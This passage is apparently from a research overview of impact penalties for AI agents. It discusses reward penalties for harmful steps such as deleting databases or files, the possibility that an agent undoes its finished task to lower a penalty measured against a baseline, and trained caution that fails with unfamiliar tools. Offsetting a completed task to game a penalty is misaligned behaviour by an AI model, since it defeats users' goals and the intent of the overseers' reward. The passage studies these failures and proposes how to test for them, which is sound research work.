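*RLVP* (2026) combines a reward for the outcome with a penalty for harmful steps, such as deleting a database. In a test with real shell commands, adding the penalty reduced harmful actions about sixfold. The small model rarely completed its tasks with or without the penalty, so the test provides little evidence about what an agent would do after succeeding.

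Suppose an agent is penalized for each harmful step and loses 5 points for deleting a file. If restoring the file doesn't return those points, the penalty gives the agent no added reason to restore it. Such a penalty therefore avoids rewarding the agent for undoing its task, but like the stepwise inaction baseline, it doesn't encourage clean-up.

The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* is closer to the original impact penalties. It keeps the comparison with a baseline action but replaces the other reward functions in attainable utility with arbitrary scoring functions. If the baseline action is doing nothing, the method would not reward an agent for undoing a finished task.

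Training can also produce caution that doesn't carry over to new situations. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that agents trained to ask before using risky tools learned to associate this habit with the tools' names. The agents lost much of the habit with unfamiliar tools unless the descriptions stated the tools' possible effects. An agent that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently in an office with other software, whether or not its training created an incentive to offset.

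None of these studies documents a deployed system that undid its own task to lower an impact penalty. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few of the studies train agents with a penalty on distance from a baseline, and a final-state test would usually record an undone task as an ordinary failure. Stronger evidence would come from training three otherwise identical software agents, one penalized against an inaction baseline, one against a stepwise inaction baseline and one not penalized, and giving each time to act after finishing its task. If only the first agent then undid its task, for example by deleting an invoice it had sent, its penalty would be the likely cause.
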